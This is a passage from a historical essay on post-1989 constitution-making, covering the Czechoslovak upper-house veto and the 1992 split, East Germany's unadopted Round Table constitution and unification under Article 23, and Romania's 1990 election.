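In January a new bill allowed the parties to recall deputies who had won seats in their name if the deputies' past offered no guarantee that they would support democracy. Several deputies asked how anyone could measure that, so the final version also allowed dismissals "in the interest of a balanced distribution of political forces".

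Parliament debated the bill on live television on 23 January 1990. Ján Riško, a communist who had once run Czechoslovak Radio, complained that members had barely had time to read the bills they were passing. He said that Civic Forum was repeating what the Communist Party had done in 1969. Other members replied that someone who had kept quiet for twenty years should stay quiet.

The bill then became the first ever to fail in that parliament. In the Slovak half of the upper house, three members voted against it and 22 abstained. They were six short of the 31 needed to block it, but nearly forty members of the upper house were absent, which made up the difference. Jičínský chaired a committee to resolve the problem, and the bill passed that evening with one vote against. Roubal thinks the Slovak members were protesting against the way parliament was being used and did not really want to stop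 the bill.

A week later more than 130 new members joined. Elster put the number of communists purged at about a hundred, while Roubal's figures for all the new members add up to more than 150, close to half of parliament. None of the new members had been elected. A Slovak deputy complained that none of the 22 people appointed to the federal parliament in December were women.

Jičínský argued in defence that the dismissed members, unlike the victims of 1969, kept their civil rights and could run in the free election in June. The power to dismiss members also expired at the end of March. But the law already allowed by-elections with several candidates, and Civic Forum preferred not to hold them. It would probably have won most of them, though perhaps not in time to keep parliament working.

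### Why they kept the old law

Lack of time was one reason for this legal continuity. The old constitution already set out how to elect a president and how to pass a law, and Civic Forum needed to do both within days. Negotiating a new procedure for each would have taken weeks. Civic Forum also lacked the people to run the country if the administration collapsed. According to Verfassungsblog, Civic Forum feared both this and the disintegration of the state.

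But the opposition did have ideas for a new constitution. Shortly before November, Jičínský and other lawyers had worked on an alternative to the one the government was drafting. They could have offered at least part of it as an interim constitution.

Their other reasons were principled. The Hungarian philosopher János Kis describes the negotiators of 1989 as acting "as if" a legitimate rule of law already existed, so that they could create one without a break in legality. Jičínský, who had helped draft the federal law of 1968, regarded it as an agreement between two nations. He was willing to change almost anything in it by an accepted procedure, but he feared that discarding it would put the common state in doubt.

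### Thirty-one votes

The Slovaks had pressed for a federation in 1968, and parliament created one that October, two months after the Soviet-led invasion. The country became two republics, each with its own government and a parliament called a National Council. The federal parliament had a lower house based on population and an upper house with 75 Czech and 75 Slovak members. *The “Velvet Split” of Czechoslovakia (1989-1992)* (Rychlík, 2018) explains that the two halves of the upper house voted separately on important matters to protect the smaller nation. After June 1990, when the lower house shrank from 200 members to 150, the required votes were as follows.

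| Decision | Lower house (150) | Czech half of upper house (75) | Slovak half of upper house (75) | Smallest group that could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic laws, government programme, votes of confidence | 76 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Constitutional changes, election of a president | 90 | 45 | 45 | 31 |

A constitutional change needed 45 votes, or three fifths, in each 75-member half of the upper house, so 31 members of either half could block it. Elster (1995), in *Transition, constitution-making and separation in Czechoslovakia*, calculated that 31 Slovak members represented about two fifteenths of the country's population. In the lower house, blocking a constitutional change took 61 members, and the Slovaks had only about 50.

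Elster attributes the veto's strength to a combination of fairly normal rules. If the upper house had voted as one body, blocking a three-fifths majority would have taken 61 members. If its two halves had voted separately but by simple majority, it would have taken 38. The two rules together reduced the number to 31. The Czechs had the same veto, but as the majority they needed it less. The constitution also provided no way to resolve a deadlock.

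None of this had mattered under communism, when the two National Councils regularly passed laws with identical wording, so for twenty years nobody had needed to know what would happen if Czech and Slovak members disagreed.

### Choices that made the veto harder to live with

Civic Forum could have reduced the problem by becoming a national party. It had branches across much of Slovakia, but it closed them and told their members to join Public Against Violence, which, Rychlík says, had insisted on this. As a result, no large political movement had to win votes in both republics.

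Civic Forum also gave up an advantage in the election law. In single-member districts, it would have swept the Czech vote, much as Solidarity had swept the Polish Senate. Havel did not want to win every seat, but he also disliked parties and wanted voters to be able to choose independent candidates. Elster notes that the single transferable vote would have met both wishes, but he found no evidence that anyone considered it. Havel's advisers persuaded him to accept proportional voting from party lists, partly by saying that they could change the system later.

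That remark led to the idea of electing the first parliament for only two years. Havel liked it because he didn't want to be president for four years. One leading politician objected that a constitution could be written in three months or in ten years, but not in two. The new leaders set themselves this short deadline within weeks of the old regime's fall. Elster thinks the short term did harm because it used up valuable time in campaigning and may have made politics more heated.

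In June 1990 Civic Forum and Public Against Violence won 170 of the 300 seats. This was an ample majority for governing, but Public Against Violence did not have even half of the Slovak seats in the upper house, let alone three fifths.

### A hyphen and an ultimatum

The first open conflict between Czechs and Slovaks was about the country's name. On 23 January 1990 Havel asked parliament to remove the word "Socialist" and expected it to agree at once. The Slovak National Council wanted "Federation of Czecho-Slovakia", so that foreigners would stop thinking of the country as a Czech state. The hyphen reminded Czechs of the weakened republic that had used it after Nazi Germany took the border regions in 1938.

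On 29 March parliament chose the name "Czechoslovak Federal Republic". Slovaks demonstrated, and slogans for independence appeared for the first time. Three weeks later the Czech members gave way, and parliament changed the name again to "Czech and Slovak Federative Republic".

After the June election, the governments negotiated the division of powers from August to November and agreed on a draft, but the Czech side then proposed amendments. On 6 December the Slovak prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, came to Prague and threatened that the Slovak National Council would declare Slovak laws superior to federal ones if anyone changed the draft. The Czechs gave in, and the law passed on 12 December. It ended the federation's exclusive control of foreign policy and defence, and required the governorship of the central bank to alternate each year between a Czech and a Slovak.

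Pithart revealed the ultimatum in a speech to a right-wing political club. Elster believes this did lasting harm, because it made Mečiar look like a successful blackmailer and left him unable to back down. According to Rychlík, the Czechs considered the law their final concession, while the Slovaks considered it a first step.

### A treaty lost on a tied vote

In 1991 both movements broke up. Václav Klaus, who wanted rapid market reform, led the largest group to come out of Civic Forum. Mečiar left Public Against Violence to start his own party, and in April the Slovak National Council's leadership removed him as prime minister. His successor, Čarnogurský, wanted the two republics to sign a treaty before anyone wrote a federal constitution. The Czechs objected that only independent states could sign such a treaty. After months of argument, experts from both sides met at Milovy in February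 1992 and produced a draft.

On 12 February the 20 members of the Slovak National Council's presidium split ten to ten on the draft, so it never reached the full council. In March the chairs of the two National Councils agreed to leave the matter to the winners of the next election.

In these years the federal parliament passed a bill of rights, a lustration law and the main laws for a market economy, but it could not agree on how the president, government and parliament should work together. In the spring of 1992, a short constitutional text on that subject failed in the upper house by two Slovak votes.

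Havel's interventions didn't help. He repeatedly asked parliament to give the president more power, including the right to call referendums. Elster says Havel failed to see that such requests would arouse suspicion coming from the president. Almost 2.5 million people signed a petition for a referendum on the future of the state, but most of them were Czechs. The bill failed because most Slovak members and nearly all the communists voted against it.

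### Two winners and no majority

In the election of 5–6 June 1992, Klaus's party came first in the Czech Republic and Mečiar's in Slovakia. The moderates who had led the revolution lost nearly all their seats. In Slovakia, Public Against Violence's successor party and its allies had expected to win and had raised the threshold for seats in the Slovak National Council from 3 to 5 percent of the vote. The successor party then fell below the new threshold.

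No federal government could take office without both Klaus and Mečiar. Klaus's coalition had 48 seats in the lower house, where a majority was 76, and its two likely partners would have brought it to only 61. In the upper house it needed one more seat for a majority in the Czech half, which it could easily find. But it also needed 38 Slovak members, and its only likely Slovak partner had eight.

Mečiar campaigned for a Slovakia that had its own seat in international organisations but remained in some kind of common state. Klaus wanted either a federation that could run a single economic policy or two separate countries. One of his negotiators called the Slovak plan a "Slovak state with Czech insurance". By 19 June the two parties had agreed that a split was the only solution they could both accept.

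On 3 July the Slovak half of the upper house blocked Havel's re-election. Two weeks later the Slovak National Council declared sovereignty, and Havel resigned within minutes. Mečiar now tried to slow the breakup because Slovakia still benefited from the federal budget, while Klaus feared that uncertainty would drive away foreign investors. In August they set 31 December as the federation's last day.

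Abolishing the federation also required a constitutional change, so members who opposed the breakup could use the veto too. The first bill failed on 1 October. A second version passed only the lower house on 18 November, then narrowly passed both houses a week later. On 1 January 1993 the Czech Republic and Slovakia became independent states.

### What people wanted

Few citizens wanted Czechoslovakia to split. In polls that Elster reprints, 5 percent of Czechs and 8 percent of Slovaks preferred two independent states in June 1990, and the figures were not much higher in the summer of 1992, after the election.

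| Preferred arrangement, summer 1992 | Czech Republic | Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| One unitary state | 38% | 14% |
| Federation of the two republics | 19% | 27% |
| Federation of more than two republics | 18% | 8% |
| Confederation | 3% | 30% |
| Two independent states | 8% | 16% |

The Czech figures add up to only 86 percent, so 14 percent of the answers are missing. Even so, Elster sees a possible explanation for the lack of protest. The most popular choice among Czechs was a unitary state, but more Slovaks wanted independence than a unitary state. The most popular choice among Slovaks was a confederation, but more Czechs wanted a split than a confederation. Separation therefore had more support on each side than the other side's favourite. Elster rightly has little confidence in this argument, since the Slovak half depends on a difference of two percentage points.

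The existing law required a referendum before a republic could secede. Klaus and Mečiar avoided it by having parliament dissolve the whole federation. The federal government argued that voters would almost certainly choose a common state, and that it could not carry out such a decision because the separation had gone too far. Rychlík largely agrees, since the same two parties would have stayed in power and polls suggested that new elections would not change that. But the argument was stronger in September than it would have been in June, and the politicians themselves had caused the delay.

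### Could the opposition have changed the rules in December 1989?

Verfassungsblog argues that the refusal to write an interim constitution or change the existing one caused a deadlock that contributed to the breakup. In 1991, before the breakup, Elster offered three reasons why nobody had changed the rules: the new leaders wanted a legitimate transition, they lacked time, and the existing text was the obvious one for everyone to settle on. He gave more weight to a fourth reason, that Slovak leaders backed their demands with the prospect of secession.

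He doubted that this was a plain threat, because most people thought Slovakia would lose money by leaving. It worked better as a warning that nationalists would become unstoppable unless Prague made concessions, much like the warnings about angry followers in the Polish talks. A politician who relies on such warnings may also strengthen the nationalists and lose control of them.

The dates suggest that Slovak pressure explains the veto's survival from 1990 onwards better than its survival in December 1989. Independence slogans first appeared in the spring of 1990, and by Rychlík's account even the Slovak National Party had not yet formally demanded independence in the first half of that year. Better explanations for December 1989 are lack of time, the wish for a legal transition, and the fact that few people had thought about the veto at all.

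Elster argues in a later article that Civic Forum might have been justified in quickly pushing through a change to the 1968 rules. The veto was unusually strong, and many Czechs thought the rules illegitimate because they dated from the Soviet occupation. But to change them legally, Civic Forum needed 45 Slovak members to vote to give up their own protection. In late November the deputies were approving almost anything, but Civic Forum did not yet plan to govern. The opportunity lasted a few weeks at most. The first law after the December appointments passed the Slovak half with only seven votes to spare, and in January that half defeated a bill.

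Civic Forum could also have declared the 1968 rules invalid. It controlled the streets of Prague and might have succeeded there, but Slovaks saw the federation as the guarantee of their equality. Abolition by decree from a Czech movement would have given Slovak nationalists a real grievance two years before Mečiar campaigned on Slovak discontent.

A more modest reform had a better chance. Civic Forum could have left each nation its veto but required only a simple majority in each half, or added a procedure for resolving deadlocks. With a simple majority, the text that failed by two votes in 1992 would have passed. The treaty would still have failed, because a tied vote stopped it in the Slovak National Council, where the federal three-fifths rule did not apply. Klaus would also still have lacked the 38 Slovak votes he needed after the election.

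### Other reasons for the split

Several other explanations don't depend on the rules of 1968. Rychlík argues that the Slovaks never shared the Czech view of Czechoslovakia as their nation state, and that by 1992 neither nation needed the other. Elster adds that a federation of two members is unstable by nature. The larger member resents equal power, the smaller one resents proportional power, and they can't form the shifting alliances that let every member of a federation of three or more win some of the time. Innes, in *The Break-up of Czechoslovakia*, emphasises how parties developed and the damage the communists did by using the constitution as a façade for centralised rule.

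Economic differences mattered less than perceptions of them. *Mapping Eastern Europe* estimates that income per person in Slovakia was 40 percent below the Czech level in 1948 and only 13 percent below it in 1988. Yet in a 1991 poll, 67 percent of Slovaks and 12 percent of Czechs said that the existing system favoured the Czechs.

Elster and Rychlík disagree about whether Klaus had to choose separation to save his reforms. Elster thinks he could have continued them within the federation, because the Czech half of the upper house could have blocked any attempt to reverse them. Rychlík replies, in effect, that Mečiar's confederation would have taken economic policy away from Prague altogether. Rychlík is more persuasive about Mečiar's demands, but Elster is right that the veto protected Klaus as well.

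The inherited rules probably made the split more likely and certainly shaped how it happened. They let a minority block any compromise that fell slightly short of general agreement, and they meant that Klaus and Mečiar needed each other in 1992. Rychlík thinks a compromise was still possible until that year's election, if the Czechs had cared less about whether republics could legally sign a treaty. The Czechs gave that question too much weight, and they did so over a long period rather than in haste.

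### Was it a failure?

The parliament of 1990 failed at its main task, and the decision to end the country involved too little public participation. But the split happened without deaths or threats of violence. Czech leaders had agreed since 1990 that they would not stop Slovakia from leaving. Both countries later joined NATO and the European Union, and Rychlík describes their relations as excellent. The split itself is hard to count as a failure, because the two nations get on better as neighbours than they did in a federation.

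The constitutions that followed were also hurried. Slovakia adopted its own on 1 September 1992, and Elster found it clumsy and ambiguous. One vague clause let three fifths of parliament remove the president for trying to destroy the democratic order. In March 1994 Mečiar's supporters wanted to use it against a president who had merely criticised him.

Klaus reportedly told the Czech drafters that they could write a constitution over a weekend. The text that parliament adopted in December created a Senate, which was supposed to provide seats for the federal deputies about to lose theirs. Many observers saw this as an incentive for the deputies to vote to end the federation. After they did, the Czech parliament lost interest in the idea, and by February 1995 it had not scheduled a Senate election.

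## East Germany: a constitution drafted, then set aside for unification

East Germany's opposition, unlike Hungary's and Czechoslovakia's, helped write a complete new constitution within four months of the old regime's fall. The draft had 136 articles, and several politicians who opposed adopting it praised it warmly. But by the time it was ready, East Germans had elected a parliament whose majority wanted to join West Germany as soon as possible. On 26 April 1990 that parliament refused even to send the draft to a committee. On 3 October East Germany became part of West Germany and came under its constitution.

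### A round table that watched the government

The Central Round Table first met in East Berlin on 7 December 1989. The ruling party had lost its constitutional monopoly six days earlier, and Krenz had resigned as head of state the day before. The old parties and the new opposition groups had roughly equal numbers of votes, and clergymen chaired the sessions.

In their founding statement, the participants in the Central Round Table accepted that they could not act as a parliament or a government (German History in Documents and Images, *Goals of the Central Round Table*, 1989). They demanded that the government inform and include them in good time when it made important decisions, and they planned to monitor it until free elections, which they set for 6 May 1990. They also agreed to start drafting a new constitution immediately.

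This was a modest programme for people facing a collapsing regime, but most of their organisations were less than three months old, and none could have staffed a ministry. Gehler's *Die Umsturzbewegungen 1989 in Mittel- und Osteuropa* dates the founding of Democracy Now to 12 September, New Forum to 19 September, Democratic Awakening to 2 October and the Social Democrats to 7 October.

The government they watched over was weak and growing weaker. Its prime minister, Hans Modrow, was a communist with a reputation as a reformer, and he had been in office for less than a month. In January protests and pressure from the Round Table made him drop his plan for a new secret service. On 5 February eight opposition politicians joined his cabinet as ministers without portfolio. One of them, Walter Romberg, later finance minister, told parliament in April that the Modrow government had failed to reform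 prices and subsidies, and that there was no longer time to do it.

### What the draft contained

All the parties and groups at the Round Table helped draft the constitution, with help from experts in both German states. *Entwurf Verfassung Deutsche Demokratische Republik* (1990) names among these experts Helmut Simon, a former judge of West Germany's constitutional court, and Bernhard Schlink, a law professor and later a famous novelist. The writer Christa Wolf worded the preamble. The Round Table saw part of the text at its last session, on 12 March, and the working group approved the full draft on 4 April.

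Blätter's *Verfassung der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik* (1990) gives the full text of the draft constitution. The draft would have made East Germany a federal state like West Germany. The article meant to name the member states has only a row of dots in place of their names, because the communists had abolished the states in 1952 and nobody had yet redrawn their borders.

Under the draft, a constitutional court of nine judges could strike down laws, and citizens could bring complaints to it free of charge. A committee of the president, delegates of the state governments and members of parliament would elect the judges by a two-thirds majority for a single 12-year term. This would have made it hard for one party to fill the court, as Fidesz later did in Hungary.

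The rule for changing the constitution was also stricter than Hungary's. It required approval by two thirds of all members of parliament and then by referendum. Citizens could propose laws, and 750,000 signatures would have forced a referendum if parliament did not pass the proposal.

The draft went furthest on social rights. It included a right to adequate housing and would have barred landlords from evicting tenants who had nowhere else to go. It also promised work or help in finding it, and would normally have required the government to put full employment first in economic policy. Employers could not have used lockouts to end workers' contracts or locked out anyone at a firm that was not on strike.

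Even the draft's admirers disagreed about what these promises meant. Gerd Poppe, who presented it to parliament for the working group, said the group had taken care to make the rights enforceable in court. Richard Schröder of the Social Democrats, who had worked on an earlier version, praised the same section but saw these rights as goals for the state, and said an unemployed person could not sue for a job. Under the draft, anyone whose rights were violated could go to court. With more time, someone would probably have had to settle the disagreement.

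The drafters expected the constitution to be temporary. Under its last article, it would lapse when an all-German constitution replaced it or when East Germany joined West Germany. The draft therefore allowed for quick unification, but East Germany could join only through an agreement approved by two thirds of parliament and by voters in a referendum.

### Why time ran out

Unlike Poles and Hungarians, East Germans could respond to their country's problems by moving to West Germany, where they would receive citizenship, housing aid and a pension. About 344,000 people did so in 1989. In January 1990, with the Wall open and a free election already scheduled, roughly 2,000 were still leaving every day. At that rate, the country of 16 million would have lost more than 4 percent of its people in a year, many of them young and skilled.

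Their departure damaged the economy further, which gave others a reason to go. Open borders also exposed East German producers to competition they had never faced. In April the agriculture minister told parliament that farms had huge amounts of produce they could not sell, while shoppers bought Western food that was more expensive but better. Farmers were demonstrating outside as he spoke.

On 28 January Modrow and the Round Table's parties agreed to bring the election forward from 6 May to 18 March because they feared that the government would not last until May. The Social Democrats, who expected to win, favoured the early date, while the civic groups had good reason to want more time. On 6 February the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, proposed a currency union, which would give East Germans the West German mark so that they did not have to move west for it.

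The other pressure came from Moscow, which had some 350,000 soldiers in East Germany. On 10 February Gorbachev told Kohl that the Germans could decide for themselves whether to unite, and in July he accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO. West German leaders reasonably worried that Gorbachev might lose power before carrying this out, and Soviet hardliners did put him under house arrest in August 1991. But a coup threatened only the agreement on unity and the withdrawal of Soviet troops. It would not have stopped the Germans from writing a constitution after unification.

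### The election of 18 March 1990

Turnout was 93 percent, and the Alliance for Germany won. Kohl had put the alliance together from three East German parties and campaigned for it before enormous crowds. The Round Table had asked the parties not to invite West German speakers, but most ignored the request.

| Party or alliance | Background | Main West German partner | Votes | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
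| Alliance for Germany | Christian Democrats (CDU), long allied with the communists, and two new parties | Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian ally | 48.0% | 192 |
| Social Democrats | founded October 1989 | Social Democrats | 21.9% | 88 |
| Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS) | the former ruling party | none | 16.4% | 66 |
| Free Democrats | new groups and a former communist ally | Free Democrats | 5.3% | 21 |
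| Alliance 90 | New Forum and other civic groups | none | 2.9% | 12 |
| Greens and Independent Women | new groups | Greens | 2.0% | 8 |
| Others | | | 3.5% | 13 |

New Forum and its allies, the best-known opposition groups of autumn 1989, won less than 3 percent of the vote. Seats were proportional to votes and there was no minimum share, so even a party with a quarter of one percent could win a seat, and the electoral system was not the cause of their poor result.

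The result seems to confirm that haste favours whoever is already organised. The East German CDU had sat in the communists' parliament for forty years and had members, offices and newspapers across the country. Its West German namesake now added money and the chancellor's support. New Forum had existed for 180 days. Hansjoachim Walther, a member of the Alliance who had belonged to an offshoot of New Forum, told the new parliament he regretted that the civic movements had not become a party in time, as the Hungarians had.

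The Alliance's real advantage was that it offered the fastest route to unity and the West German mark, rather than its organisation or West German backing. The former ruling party had the best organisation but got only 16 percent. The Social Democrats also had a rich West German partner, and they had led the polls for weeks.

One civic-group activist told Feffer, in *Creating a Parallel Society*, that most of the people he worked with wanted democracy first and unification second. The introduction to *The Revolutions of 1989* (Mueller, Gehler and Suppan, 2015) cites the civic groups' attitude to unity as an example of prominent dissidents being less sensitive to popular feeling than people on the ground. Another seven weeks would have helped the groups find candidates and print posters, but probably would not have helped them persuade voters to wait for unification.

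### Article 23 or Article 146

West Germany's constitution offered two ways to unite. Its drafters had called it the Basic Law in 1949 because they meant it to serve only until all Germans could take part in writing a constitution. It had nevertheless lasted for forty years and worked well.

Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join the Federal Republic, and the Basic Law would then apply there too. The Saarland, a small region under French control after the war, had joined this way in 1957. The East German parliament could start the process on its own by declaring that the country was joining. Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people came into force. This second route meant electing an assembly for both states, drafting a text and probably holding a referendum.

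Supporters of Article 23 mainly wanted speed and certainty. The Basic Law had a respected court, forty years of case law and thousands of lawyers trained in it. An assembly might take years and could make the text worse. East Germany would also enter the European Community as part of an existing member, without a separate application.

Supporters of Article 146 wanted the two states to unite as equals. Werner Schulz of Alliance 90 objected that the Basic Law reflected the circumstances of the 1940s, and that adopting it would not by itself give East Germans the democratic habits West Germans had developed under it. He added that voters had never approved the Basic Law in a referendum, whereas they had approved East Germany's communist constitution in 1968. He guessed that two thirds of the members in front of him had voted for it. The comparison is a weak argument because the 1968 referendum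 took place under a dictatorship.

A new assembly would have given East Germans less influence than its supporters implied. West Germany had about 62 million people and East Germany 16 million, so easterners would have had one seat in five in an assembly elected by population. They would have needed western allies to get anything they wanted. They had the most leverage before unification, when their own parliament could still set conditions, which was a good argument for passing the Round Table draft first.

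### No time for the detour

The new parliament, the Volkskammer, held its first session on 5 April, the day after the working group finished. It began by amending the communist constitution. Every party group in the Volkskammer (1990) signed the first motion, which started by deleting the preamble.

Members first debated the Round Table draft on 19 April, and the transcript is in the Bundestag archive. Poppe asked them to put the draft into force provisionally and hold a referendum on 17 June. He complained that the old constitution needed changing every week and would remain part of the Stalinist system. He argued that people who had given themselves a constitution could enter a united Germany with self-respect, whereas uniting first would amount to submission.

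Poppe also cited a West German poll from earlier that month. In it, 42 percent of East Germans wanted a new East German constitution, 38 percent wanted a new German one, and only 9 percent wanted to adopt the Basic Law as it stood.

The governing parties answered that the voters had already decided. Brigitta Kögler of Democratic Awakening said that the election had abolished the old constitution and that a new one would only get in the way of unity. A new constitution would also bring back two-thirds majorities for changes that parliament could otherwise make by simple majority. Becker of the CDU thought any constitution needed time to mature. He warned that if the Basic Law did not come to East Germany, people would leave for West Germany, where it already applied.

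The poll and the election conflict less than either side admitted. People can prefer a new constitution and still not want to wait for one, and the poll figures Poppe quoted do not show how long respondents would have waited. The election showed that most voters wanted unity quickly, but not that they objected to a referendum on the terms.

Schröder raised the best practical objection. If parliament adopted the draft at once, the country would have a constitution that presupposed states and a tax system that did not yet exist, but waiting until they did would leave people's rights unprotected in the meantime. He wanted to pass new constitutional rules in packages as the reforms progressed, using the draft as a source. The draft partly met his objection, since it would have created the states on the day it came into force and left their borders to a later law.

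The members also had little time to read the draft. Schröder said that the text had appeared in a newspaper only the day before. Schulz replied that his group had given the Volkskammer 300 copies two weeks earlier, and suggested that members ask their party leaders what had happened to the copies.

A week later Alliance 90 and the Greens moved that parliament adopt the draft provisionally and call a referendum. Becker called this a detour for which there was no time. The Social Democrats also opposed the motion, but wanted the constitutional committee to hear the arguments without haste. According to the Bundestag's record, parliament voted 179 to 167 against sending the motion to the committee, with four abstentions.

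The vote was close, but it only decided whether a committee would discuss the draft. The committee had the same party balance as the full parliament, so it would almost certainly have rejected the draft. Still, parliament had time for a committee discussion, whatever it thought of a referendum. Representatives of several parties that voted no had approved the draft at the Round Table three weeks earlier.

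### Two treaties and a patched constitution

Blätter's chronicle records that the new prime minister, Lothar de Maizière of the CDU, discussed the currency treaty with Kohl in Bonn on 24 April, two days before the vote. Uwe-Jens Heuer, a law professor in the PDS group, quoted a draft from that day under which the treaty would take precedence over conflicting East German law, including the constitution. Heuer concluded that the treaty would then be the country's constitution.

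Romberg, the finance minister, told the same session that he wished there were more time to introduce the currency union. But the two governments signed the treaty on 18 May, and on 1 July the West German mark became East Germany's currency. Wages and pensions converted at one to one, and savings above a certain limit at two to one. These rates were generous to households but ruinous for firms, which now had to pay in a strong currency for work much less productive than in the West. By the end of the year industrial output was about half its 1989 level.

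East Germany meanwhile kept its communist constitution in a heavily altered form. According to Blätter, a commission of experts drafted a transitional constitution in one weekend in early May, but parliament never adopted it. Instead, on 17 June, the day the Round Table had proposed for its referendum, parliament passed a short law of constitutional principles. When the PDS later proposed a constitutional court, one of the smaller party groups replied in the Volkskammer (1990) that setting one up would take more time than the country had left. East Germany therefore spent its last months with a patchwork constitution, as Hungary had, but without a constitutional court to interpret it.

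On 23 August parliament voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany under Article 23. The unification treaty, signed eight days later, settled how West German law would apply in the east, with exceptions and transitional periods that fill hundreds of pages. Parliament approved it on 20 September by 299 votes to 80.

The Round Table draft required a two-thirds majority in parliament, or 267 of the 400 members, and both votes would have met it. The draft's only other requirement was a referendum, which was not held. East Germans would almost certainly have voted yes, and a vote in September need not have delayed unification by more than a few weeks. They could then have approved the terms themselves. The Round Table's plan would have been far less of an obstacle to unity than its opponents claimed.

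### The promise to look again

The unification treaty deleted Article 23 of the Basic Law. This deletion assured Poland that Germany would claim no further territory. The treaty kept a revised Article 146 and recommended that the united parliament consider within two years whether to amend the Basic Law and whether to hold a referendum on it. This looked like a sensible compromise, because Germany would unite quickly under rules that worked and then discuss them calmly.

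The Joint Constitutional Commission, with 64 members from the two houses of parliament, met from 1992 to 1993. A recommendation needed two thirds of its votes, which gave the Christian Democrats a veto, and they saw little reason to change a successful constitution. Citizens sent about 800,000 petitions. The resulting amendments of 1994 addressed several of the same matters as the Round Table draft, but more cautiously.

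| Subject | Round Table draft, 1990 | Basic Law after 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Duty of the state and all citizens; people could demand data and associations could sue | Protection becomes a goal of the state |
| Women | State must work towards equality in jobs, training, family and social security | State promotes equality in practice |
| Disability | No discrimination | No discrimination |
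| Work and housing | Rights to both, with help from the state | No change |
| National referendums on laws | Possible with 750,000 signatures | No change |
| Popular vote on the constitution itself | Required | None |

The disability clause mattered to people such as Jürgen Demloff, a PDS member who had asked for one in the April 1990 debate. He had to speak from the edge of the chamber, where members with disabilities sat without desks. But the commission never came close to proposing a new constitution or a referendum. Elster's observation about constitution-making in quiet times fits this case well, because there was no time to write a constitution before unification and no need for one afterwards.

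East Germans had more success in their own states. All five adopted constitutions between 1992 and 1994, and voters in Brandenburg, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Thuringia approved theirs in referendums. Brandenburg's included many of the Round Table's ideas on social rights and direct democracy. Jaggi argues in *Revolutionary Constitutional Lawmaking in Germany* that the revolution had its own constitutional agenda, which went beyond the Basic Law, and that the eastern states did not adopt West German constitutional law unconditionally. This is a useful correction, although only a small part of what the Round Table had planned survived.

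### Did East Germans write their own founding rules?

The critics are right that East Germans had no part in writing the constitution they received. West Germans wrote it in 1949, and most of those who might have revised it in 1993 were also West Germans. The one draft that East Germans did write was never put to the voters.

However, East Germans chose the route in a free election with a turnout few democracies reach, and the parliament they elected approved the terms by more than two thirds. It would have been strange for a draft by the unelected Round Table to override the first parliament with a mandate, and the Round Table itself asked only for a parliamentary vote and a referendum. East Germans also received a better constitution than the hurried ones in neighbouring countries. Hungary had added West German parts to a communist text, but East Germany took over the whole West German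 system, including its judges and case law, so the parts already fitted together.

This also solved a shortage of expertise, since a country with few independent lawyers can borrow a constitution more easily than it can put a new one into practice. Walther, a mathematician, told the Volkskammer that it probably had fewer lawyers than any other German parliament, because people with democratic instincts had avoided a subject so full of ideology. Schöneburg, in *Vom Ludergeruch der Basisdemokratie*, traces the problem to a 1958 conference that bound legal scholars to the party's view of law as an instrument.

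Only East Germany could use this remedy. No other country in the region had a richer neighbor that shared its language, treated its people as citizens and already had a constitutional clause for admitting it.

Some Germans now trace eastern discontent back to the choice of Article 23. In a 2022 survey for the federal government, 39 percent of easterners were satisfied with how democracy worked in Germany, compared with 59 percent of westerners. In recent years, researchers who track several thousand top positions have found that East Germans, about a fifth of the population, hold about 12 percent of them. The gap is especially wide in the courts, the armed forces and big business.

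These figures show that the east feels less well served and is under-represented, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the constitutional route. Satisfaction in the east had been 48 percent only two years earlier, a change that the decisions of 1990 can't explain by themselves. Mass unemployment in the 1990s and the departure of many young people are at least as plausible as causes. East Germans may be scarce in top jobs partly because the east imported a complete legal system that western lawyers and officials already knew how to run. But the Round Table had modelled much of its draft on the Basic Law, and a new all-German constitution would have needed the same experts.

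The eastern states allow a rough check of whether voting on a constitution creates lasting attachment to democratic institutions. If it does, Brandenburg and Thuringia, which held referendums, should differ from Saxony, which did not. In the state elections of September 2024, the far-right Alternative for Germany won 29 percent in Brandenburg, 33 percent in Thuringia and 31 percent in Saxony. These results show no sign that the referendums made a difference, but three states and one party's vote are weak evidence, and approving a finished text involves citizens less than helping to write it.

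## Who gained from speed and who gained from delay

Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia held their founding elections within four weeks of one another in 1990, a few months after their communist leaders fell. People from the old regime won clearly in Romania and Bulgaria and lost badly in Czechoslovakia. So a hurried election mostly favours whoever runs the state in the months before the vote, not simply whoever is organised. Delay also benefited officials and managers in Poland and Hungary, who had time to turn their control of state firms into property. The secret-police files in both countries stayed closed for years.

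### The Front that promised to step aside

Romania's regime fell in a week. On 15 December 1989 a crowd gathered in Timișoara to stop the eviction of a Hungarian pastor, László Tőkés. Two days later soldiers and secret police fired on demonstrators there, and on 22 December the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled by helicopter from the roof of Communist Party headquarters in Bucharest. Within hours, a small group in the same building declared itself in charge and took the name National Salvation Front. Its leader was Ion Iliescu, a career party official who had fallen out of favour in 1971.

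No organised opposition in Romania could compete with the National Salvation Front. Two American institutes, NDI and NRIIA, sent 60 observers to the election that followed, and their report contrasts Romania with Poland and Czechoslovakia, where Solidarity and Charter 77 had existed for years. The Front was also popular at first because it had replaced a hated dictator and quickly ended the rationing of heat and light.

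On 28 December the Front promised free elections and said it would govern only until they were held. On 23 January it announced that it would run in them. After large demonstrations it agreed to share power with other parties in a provisional council, which was supposed to have 180 members, half of them from the Front. The council grew larger than that, and the Front dominated it.

The pre-war Liberal and Peasant parties had registered again only in January. On 1 February they asked to delay the election until at least September, so that voters could learn how competitive elections worked. The council refused and set the date for 20 May. This date suited the Front very well, though the Front also had a respectable argument for it, because a delay would have let it govern even longer without being elected.

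The Front had the television service, the printing presses, the vehicles and the telephone lines. Its opponents had to build parties from nothing and run a national campaign in the same few months, and their candidates often faced intimidation and sometimes serious beatings. Voters got most of their information from television. Shortly before the vote, a televised demonstration of how to stamp a ballot showed the stamp landing on the Front's list.

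Iliescu won 85 percent of the presidential vote, and the Front won about two thirds of the vote for each house of parliament, according to CSCE's *Parliamentary and Presidential Elections in Romania* (1990). The next largest party, which represented the Hungarian minority, got about 7 percent. The observers found many irregularities but no systematic fraud, and did not think they had changed the outcome.

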